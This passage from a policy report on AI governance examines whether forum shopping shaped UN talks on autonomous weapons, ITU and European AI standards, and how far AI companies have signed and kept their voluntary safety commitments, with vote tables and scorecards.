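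Cihon and colleagues say such treaties involve a choice between breadth (many participants) and depth (strict rules). Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change chose breadth, with few legal obligations, so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, while those of the landmine treaty chose depth. Cihon and colleagues also mention a proposal to cover military AI with separate treaties on testing, responsibility and limits to use, in the hope that the great powers would accept at least one.

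Governments followed the landmine model in 2008, when they banned cluster munitions in a separate treaty. In 2011 the United States and other countries outside that treaty proposed a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many newer cluster munitions. More than 50 governments objected that it would make the weapons seem acceptable again. The CCW's consensus rule let them block the protocol, which protected the stricter 2008 treaty.

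### The General Assembly takes up the subject

Many governments and campaign groups were frustrated that years of talks in the expert group had brought no notable progress, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. More than 60 UN members don't belong to the CCW, so they have no vote in it. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, argued that the Assembly could also discuss matters the Geneva talks had neglected, such as ethics, human rights law, the spread of the weapons and the danger of an arms race.

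The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. The vote counts come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, two reports by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), and Løvold.

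| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Talks in New York, open to all UN members |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | The expert group should finish its text, with a view to negotiations |
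| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | The CCW should move to negotiations |

The full Assembly votes again on what the committee approves. It passed the 2023 text with 152 votes in favour and the 2024 text with 166 in favour, 3 against and 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Small differences between the committee and Assembly totals mean little, because some delegations miss one of the two votes. The important change is that the United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and against it in 2025 and 2026.

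The New York talks, held over two days in May 2025, were informal and had no power to draft rules, but they were the first UN talks on autonomous weapons open to every UN member. The Assembly then returned the subject to the CCW in Geneva. None of the Assembly's four resolutions started a separate treaty negotiation, and the 2025 and 2026 texts urged the CCW to move ahead with its work. Assembly resolutions don't bind governments, so the CCW's members were free to ignore them.

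### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

In November 2023, two weeks after the First Committee's first vote, the CCW's members gave the expert group the new task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by the end of 2026. This wording left open whether the result would be a treaty or a voluntary code. The group's Dutch chair kept a draft that delegates revised from session to session.

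At the end of 2025, 46 countries had said they were ready to negotiate a treaty or other instrument based on the draft. By September 2026 there were 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. The group also counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in general.

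The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. The report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari explains how much this leaves open. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the final text covers components "operating together". Suppose a surveillance drone films a village, a computer in another country marks a vehicle in the footage, and a missile launcher fires at it, but a different camera could have supplied the footage. Under the older wording, the drone's camera would count as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. Under the new wording, Sari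 thinks any sensor that could supply data for such an attack might count, and governments might then have to review its legality as they would a weapon's. The chair, however, told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report understates how much the group achieved but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down. Both wanted a treaty, and they disagree mainly about whether the report could still lead to one.

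### How the November conference ended

At a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the CCW's members had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian diplomat chairing the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres sent a video message asking for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

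A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording then changed.

| When | What governments would work on |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mainly to clarify and codify existing law |
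| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiations, by consensus, on an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. The agreed text doesn't settle whether the instrument will be binding, so Russia or the United States can still veto a protocol at the end.

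The work will continue until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The CCW's members have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, which goes further than what they did in 2019. But in October 2023 Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a finished treaty by 2026, and governments have not agreed to start negotiating one.

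The First Committee voted on 29 October, about three weeks before the conference, so its resolution urges the CCW to take a step the CCW has since declined to take.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also made political declarations, which cover more of military AI than the CCW does but aren't binding. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

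The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 governments have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The endorsing governments promise to review the legality of AI weapons, test them, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

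These declarations resemble the separate agreements on testing and responsibility that Cihon and colleagues mention, except that they are voluntary. The United States supported the Assembly's resolution in 2023, the year it launched its declaration, and turned against the Assembly's resolutions only after a change of government. This suggests that it was not using the declaration merely to look responsible while avoiding a treaty. By 2026 it was also staying out of the voluntary text in Spain, so its resistance was no longer limited to binding law.

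### Did the second forum help?

The favourable reading is that the Assembly put pressure on the CCW. The expert group received its stronger mandate two weeks after the first resolution, and the number of countries ready to negotiate rose from 46 to 76 in less than a year. The resolutions also showed how isolated the opponents were, which is hard to see in the CCW because it never votes. In 2026, 97% of the countries voting for or against the First Committee's text supported it.

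The timing suggests that pressure from the Assembly influenced the CCW talks, but it doesn't prove much. The CCW's members review the group's mandate regularly, and many of the governments behind the Assembly's resolutions were also pushing for a better mandate in Geneva. The pressure didn't sway the main opponents, since Russia opposed both the first and last resolutions and the United States moved toward opposition.

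As in the invented example of venues A and B, a threat to leave works only if the others want the state to stay. Here the majority was threatening to leave, and Russia and the United States had little to fear because a treaty agreed elsewhere wouldn't bind them. They would lose only the comfort of having no treaty at all. So in November the majority made the concessions, because it still wanted the two countries to take part.

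The main military powers have stayed outside any rule on autonomous weapons by using the original forum, the CCW, where each of them had a veto. The second forum did not create this outcome. Russia has long argued that the CCW is the right place for the subject and that parallel talks would undermine it. This reverses the usual worry about forum shopping, because the established body was the lenient venue and the governments that wanted strict rules looked for another.

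The majority has won votes in New York but has never used them to open negotiations there. Løvold thinks countries serious about AI weapons will now have to act outside the CCW, and they have two precedents within the UN, besides the landmine model.

In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. A few days later, the treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. In 2017, governments used an Assembly mandate to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 countries supported it. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined it.

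The nuclear example looks closer to autonomous weapons, because the military powers think the technology could decide a war, whereas soldiers had other ways to do most of what landmines did. Inspectors can also count destroyed mines, while a software change might turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. But many medium-sized countries now build armed drones, so a treaty without the great powers could still bind a good number of producers and users.

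Moving the talks would probably lose some votes. Austria and 20 other countries proposed the 2025 resolution, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and none of them is a major military power. An American ally can much more easily support a resolution urging the CCW to negotiate than join negotiations that the United States boycotts. Even within the CCW, only 70 of the 128 members had said they were ready to negotiate, fewer than the 86 that would make two-thirds.

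Forum shopping has brought more countries into the discussion and may have improved the expert group's mandate, but so far it has produced neither faster nor weaker rules. Putting autonomous weapons under a single AI organisation would have helped only if that organisation could decide by vote, and the governments that blocked negotiations in Geneva would have been unlikely to agree to that.

### Why civilian AI rules leave out the military

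The main general agreements on AI don't cover military uses. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company uses them. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a hospital, the Act applies to the hospital's use. A police force that adopts a system built for soldiers must also comply. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention excludes national defence. It also lets its members exempt activities that protect national security, although these must still respect human rights law. The UN's Global Dialogue and China's WAICO also cover only civilian AI.

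UNESCO's recommendation is a partial exception. It says that, as a rule, people should not hand life and death decisions to AI systems. Russia and China accepted that sentence, though it doesn't bind them.

Most of these exclusions result from older decisions about what governments will share rather than from fragmentation, so merging the bodies would not remove them. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 put national defence outside its remit, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. China and the Western governments disagree about much of AI governance, yet they made the same exclusions in separate organisations and would very likely have made them in a joint one too.

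One body can cover both the military and civilian sides of a technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversaw the destruction of military stockpiles and also inspects civilian chemical plants. Governments gave it both tasks after agreeing to ban the weapons, but they have reached no such agreement on AI.

Dividing the work leaves some uses of AI with little specific law. Suppose a program ranks suspected fighters and an officer approves each strike after looking at the screen for twenty seconds. The expert group's description probably doesn't cover the program, because a human intervenes, and the EU's AI Act exempts it as military. The laws of war still require the officer to take precautions to spare civilians, but they set no minimum review time or accuracy standard for the program. The declarations on military AI deal with such systems, and in 2024 the General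 Assembly began a separate discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons.

Border guards and police could use autonomous weapons too. The CCW covers armed conflict, so a protocol on these weapons might not apply to an armed drone patrolling a border in peacetime. If the government calls the patrol a matter of national security, the AI Act may not apply either, and people at the border would have to rely on general human rights law.

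## Technical standards: companies with several standards bodies to choose from

Manufacturers build surveillance cameras and drones to technical standards, which specify how a product should work or how an organisation should make it. Roberts and colleagues listed four bodies that write such standards for AI: ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), the IEC (its counterpart for electrical technology), the IEEE (an engineers' association) and the ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency). They wrote that the overlap between these bodies lets companies "forum shop".

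They made the claim in one sentence, without an example or a source. Just before it, they cited the journal article in which Cihon and colleagues treated forum shopping as possibly beneficial. So the claim shows at most that companies have a choice. Whether companies can use that choice to get lenient standards depends on how the standards bodies work and who adopts their standards.

### Who votes, and when a standard becomes law

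| Body | Members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national standards body per country | National bodies, with one vote each |
| IEEE | Engineers and companies | The people or companies that join the ballot on a standard |
| ITU | 193 governments and about 900 companies, universities and other organisations | Usually all members by consensus, but only governments have a formal vote |
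| CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies | National standards bodies of 34 countries | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries |

ISO and the IEC write AI standards together in a subcommittee called SC 42, so a company effectively has three international venues to choose from. At ISO and the IEC, it has to work through a national body and then win over other countries' bodies. At the IEEE, three-quarters of those voting for or against a draft have to approve it.

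Companies pay to join the ITU and can propose and draft standards there, but they can't cast formal votes, according to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. They have more influence than this suggests, because most texts never come to a vote. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* reports that delegates have described ITU standards as "increasingly written by companies".

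A technical standard is voluntary unless a government writes it into law or a customer requires it, as a city might of companies bidding to supply its cameras. EU law uses a softer method called presumption of conformity. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it meets those requirements.

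Trade law gives companies another reason to want an international standard. Under WTO rules, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards, but the rules don't specify which bodies' standards qualify. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), a study of China's part in standard-setting, notes that ISO, IEC and ITU standards are generally thought to qualify. A company that fails to get its text adopted by ISO could therefore still benefit from having the ITU adopt it.

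### Facial recognition at the ITU

The best-known case became public in December 2019, when the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported, based on leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The ITU registered the work on the main proposal, from China Telecom, in November 2017, according to its record *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), though later accounts date the proposal to 2019.

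Under China Telecom's draft, a facial recognition system should be able to extract facial features from video, store them in a searchable database, and compare one face with another, one face with a library, or two libraries with each other. The suggested uses included finding suspects, checking in hotel guests, recognising customers and tracking people who often appeared at certain spots in a shopping mall. ITIF reports that the stored features included race and skin colour, and that police could compare a national list of fugitives with the local population. Wouters, in *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*, adds that the draft contained no safeguards for personal data or privacy.

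The companies had commercial reasons to choose the ITU. Experts told the Financial Times that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield of the campaign group Global Partners Digital said that African states lacked the resources to write their own. Many of these countries were already buying Chinese equipment. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) describes a long-running Chinese effort to make international standards match existing Chinese products, which saves their makers from redesigning them.

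Chinese organisations were also stronger at the ITU than elsewhere. They held 29% of the positions for experts who lead its work on particular technical questions, compared with 5% for American organisations, according to *Geopolitics of digital standards*. Among 100 ISO committees on digital subjects, China provided 7% of the secretariats and the United States 24%.

It is harder to show that the companies behind the proposal were looking for leniency. The ITU group that received it had worked on video surveillance for years, so it was a natural venue. ISO and the IEC had their own standard on the subject in 2019, since revised as *Information technology — Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* (2024), which also covers matching faces against a watchlist. Opponents of the Chinese draft argued that the subject belonged with ISO and the IEC, but nobody seems to have shown that China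 Telecom had tried there first and met stricter demands.

There is better evidence of a choice between procedures inside the ITU. China Telecom's draft began under the "alternative" approval process, which is meant for purely technical texts. In spring 2020 the European Commission, supported by the United States, Canada and Australia, argued that the draft had policy implications and needed the stricter "traditional" process. The ITU moved it to that process the same year. If the proposers picked the lighter procedure on purpose, this was much like forum shopping, and merging the ITU with other bodies would not have prevented it.

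In December 2020, China Telecom again asked the group to accept the standard, at a meeting that one of its own employees chaired. Twenty EU members, Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and Japan objected. The following April, 19 European countries and the EU submitted *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), a proposal to drop the work, and the group agreed. The need for consensus has let Russia hold up rules on autonomous weapons, but here it let governments with stricter privacy laws block a permissive text.

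### What the ITU approved, and who used it

That was one of 33 items on surveillance before the ITU's study groups in the period that began in 2017. Editors from Chinese organisations led all 33. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15, dropped two and was still working on the other 16. Although it rejected a text devoted to facial recognition, it approved others that included it. One, approved in 2019, describes how users can take a picture of a person and search large amounts of video for similar faces, clothing or bodies.

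Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) describes a more obvious commercial success. In June 2019 the ITU accepted a smart street light standard from ZTE and China Mobile that resembled a product ZTE already sold. Other proposals have moved slowly. The two editors of the rejected text on faces also began *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018), which the ITU carried over into its 2025–2028 study period.

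It is unclear who has used the approved standards. The experts who mentioned adoption as policy were speaking of ITU standards in general, and didn't name a country that had adopted one of these. Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries by 2019, according to figures Wouters cites, so their products were spreading without the facial recognition standard. ITIF notes that years after the ITU approved a standard on inspecting internet traffic in 2012, nobody could say who used it.

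ITIF thinks the problem is largely confined to the ITU. It argues that authoritarian governments prefer the agency because governments control it, and that ISO, the IEC and the IEEE avoid such disputes because they are open and led by industry. But these bodies could also have avoided disputes because fewer people were watching their work. One joint committee of ISO and the IEC has adopted more than 100 standards on biometrics, and *Geopolitics of digital standards* considers it likely that surveillance systems use some of them, with similar risks of discrimination. Some participants in the April 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that campaign groups and small organisations had trouble joining ISO's work.

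### European standards for the AI Act

In the EU, companies have much less choice between bodies. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Experts sent by national standards bodies draft the texts in CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21. A standard gains legal effect only after the Commission has checked that it matches the law, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A company can still use an IEEE standard instead, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity.

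*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of complying efficiently with the EU AI Act. The study included interviews with 23 European organisations, among them the AI developers Mistral and Helsing. Without harmonised standards, each company has to work out for itself what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy requires.

The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. One reason for the delay is that JTC 21 couldn't simply copy the international texts. CEN-CENELEC says the committee adopts ISO/IEC standards where it can and writes its own where European law needs something else. International and European requirements differ considerably on risk management. ISO/IEC guidance treats risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental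 rights. A bank could be very good at limiting its losses on bad loans and still use software that unfairly rejects applicants.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus. A small group is quicker, but an organisation outside it has less chance to argue for a stricter or more lenient text.

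The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, which includes procedures for designing, testing and monitoring a system and for reporting serious incidents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal.

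Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, calls EN 18286 a "home-grown" European standard, rather than one taken from ISO and the IEC. But according to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a guide from the British standards body BSI, the standard explains how its contents correspond to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of that work for EN 18286 but still has to fill the gaps.

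Other standards are further behind. CEN's members did not receive the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment until May 2026. The delay is less pressing now because the EU amended the Act this year, postponing its full effect until 2028.

Giving one body the job of drafting the EU's AI standards has not settled who influences them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to make the drafting more transparent. The complainant had also questioned the Commission about the range of experts on JTC 21. A company that can't take its proposal to a friendlier body has more reason to send people to the one drafting the standards.

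### How the bodies work together

The standards bodies have long had ways to avoid writing the same text twice. ISO and the IEC have a joint committee on information technology. The ITU worked with that committee on H.264, a format for compressing video, and each side published the result under its own number, so anyone who makes a video player can follow either version.

This cooperation continues. In January 2025 the ITU's multimedia group met in Geneva alongside the ISO/IEC subcommittee on coding pictures and sound, and 499 people from 39 countries attended the ITU's part of the event, according to ITU (2025). A Huawei employee chaired the ITU group. The ITU's plan for its work on visual surveillance, *Intelligent visual systems and services*, also lists ISO/IEC and IEC committees and an industry group for camera makers as partners.

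Gehring and Faude would expect this, since overlapping bodies waste their members' money. But a joint meeting mainly shows that experts want their technical formats to match. They might still disagree on how accurate a facial recognition system must be before the police may use it.

### The easiest standard or the most widely accepted one

Companies might want a lenient standard because it costs less to meet, or a single standard because it opens more markets. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise described standards as a consolidating force, because many parties can agree on one text instead of writing dozens.

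Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera maker can design its product to a lenient standard for €1 million or a strict one for €3 million. Buyers who accept either standard would bring in €4 million, and buyers who insist on the strict one would bring in another €6 million. The company would be left with €3 million from the lenient design, €7 million from the strict one, or €6 million from making both, so it does best with the strict standard. If the buyers who insist on the strict standard brought in less than €2 million, the lenient design would be more profitable.

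A company's preference among standards bodies depends on which buyers it hopes to reach. Chinese surveillance companies had many customers in countries that were thought to follow the ITU, and little to lose if Europe ignored the text. A company that wants to sell recruitment software in the EU has good reason to follow EN 18286, and may then use the same procedures everywhere. Some participants in the April discussion expected the EU's standards to become a worldwide benchmark in this way, and worried that organisations outside the EU would have little influence on them.

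The first reading would gain support if a company faced demanding conditions in one body, took its proposal to another, got an easier text and then used that text with buyers or regulators. The facial recognition case doesn't fit, because China Telecom isn't known to have tried another body first and the ITU never approved its text. The second reading would gain support if companies followed EN 18286 for products they don't sell in Europe, or pressed ISO to adopt the stricter parts of EN 18286 so that they needed only one set of procedures.

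Researchers could look for the first pattern by tracking proposals from one body to another, but only ITU members can read that body's drafts, including the 2021 proposal to stop work on facial recognition. Public tenders for surveillance systems are easier to obtain, and would show whether the countries that buy Chinese cameras ask for ITU standards, ISO/IEC standards or none.

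## Safety commitments: which promises AI companies signed and kept

Standards bodies can take years to finish a text, while AI companies release new models every few months. Since 2023, governments have therefore also asked the makers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to sign safety commitments, voluntary public promises about testing, security, risk thresholds and disclosure. Companies have had five sets of commitments to choose from. A company that wanted lenient treatment could have signed only the weakest set.

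### Five texts in just over three years

Seven companies made the first promises at the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made pictures and sound, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

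The July version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues. So a company whose new model only matched OpenAI's GPT-4 had promised nothing about that model. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than each company's own best existing model.

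The G7 countries published a code of conduct in October 2023 as part of their Hiroshima Process on AI. Its 11 points cover many of the same topics and add data protection and technical standards. Companies don't sign the code, but since February 2025 they have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire about how they apply it. The OECD publishes the answers.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a set of safety commitments, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it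 could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But companies set the thresholds themselves, and they could change their approach under the text as long as they published their reasons.

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

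The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training or internal use. They also agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration sets no thresholds and includes no promise to hold back a dangerous model, so on this point it is weaker than the Seoul text, which it cites as groundwork. It is more specific than the Seoul text about incidents. Governments and companies agreed to work on shared alerts, and governments promised whistleblowers a confidential way to report serious risks.

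### Who signed

| Company | White House | Seoul | EU code | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Google, IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

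The table leaves out the G7 code because it has no signatories. A "no" in the table doesn't always mean that a company refused to sign. The White House dealt with companies based or active in the United States, and Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, the same month as the first White House promises. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed a set of safety promises drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024, so Chinese companies had another text to choose from.

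The list of Paris signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and says the declaration is open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation.

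*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacked effective enforcement.

### Meta, xAI and the European code

Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul promises, but the code was the first text backed by a regulator. The refusal therefore fits the idea that companies avoid promises with consequences.

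Refusing to sign the code didn't release Meta from the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, and it gave up the main benefit of signing, which is knowing what the AI Office expects to see. It may have wanted to argue later that the Act requires less than the code does. That would be an attempt to get a more lenient reading of one law without involving another venue.

xAI signed the safety chapter and left out the other two. It said that parts of the Act and the code were bad for innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. If xAI had been looking for the least demanding safety rules, it chose badly, because the chapter it accepted contains the duties to assess severe risks, report incidents and hold back unacceptable models. The chapters it declined deal with documentation of its models and use of other people's work to train them. xAI's selective signing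 is good evidence that companies pick the parts that suit their business, but those parts were not the weakest on safety.

### How 16 companies kept their White House promises

To find out whether the White House promises had any effect, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

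OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each got 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The average across all signatories was a little over half. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
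| Name uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

These figures measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret scores zero for security, even though that secrecy may be sensible. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting weights, and the average was 17%, but some of those eleven hardly develop models of their own, so the promise made little sense for them. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-made content, is inflated by companies that got full marks because they don't make image or audio models. The companies that do make them averaged 84%.

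Some promises were also too vague to break. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't show whether a company changed anything because of its promise. Every company reported what its models could do, but a company would do that anyway to attract customers.

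### After Seoul: late, missing and thin frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a document by a deadline. In February 2025, just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by late 2025, and that the other eight included all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

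*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring commitment on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%.

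As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a low score against nuclear power standards is unsurprising in such a young field. Falling short of 54% is harder to excuse, because a company could reach that score using only commitments that AI companies had already put in writing. The widest gap was in governance, such as who can stop a release and who audits that decision. Banks and airlines have known how to organise this for decades. Seven of the 12 frameworks had no role for internal auditors.

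The study scored only what companies wrote down, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for its promise of yearly external audits, compared with 10% for Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less capable models may find strong promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

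The reports under the G7 code are even harder to judge, because companies describe their own practices and the OECD doesn't check or grade their answers. The first answers to the OECD's questionnaire, published in April 2025, came from twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI. The questionnaire covers subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and the labelling of AI content. Readers can still compare what companies claim, which is some improvement on the White House commitments. Those called for public reports on the models, but not on how companies were keeping their other promises.

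### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest broad assessment. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Scores follow the American university grade scale, from 0 to 4.3. The last column shows how many of the four signed texts in the earlier table each company has accepted so far.

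| Company | Grade | Score | Texts signed, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 4 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 3 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 2 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1, and part of another |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 3 |

Companies that signed more texts generally scored better, but signing may explain little of the difference. A company with a large safety team finds it easier both to sign and to score well, and some of these commitments count towards the index score. Mistral, the clearest exception, signed every text from Seoul onwards but still came last, well below Meta, which turned down the two most recent ones. About 17 months after Mistral's safety framework was due under the Seoul promise, the experts advised the company to publish a full one. Mistral may have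 shown more to the EU's AI Office, but the public can't check that.

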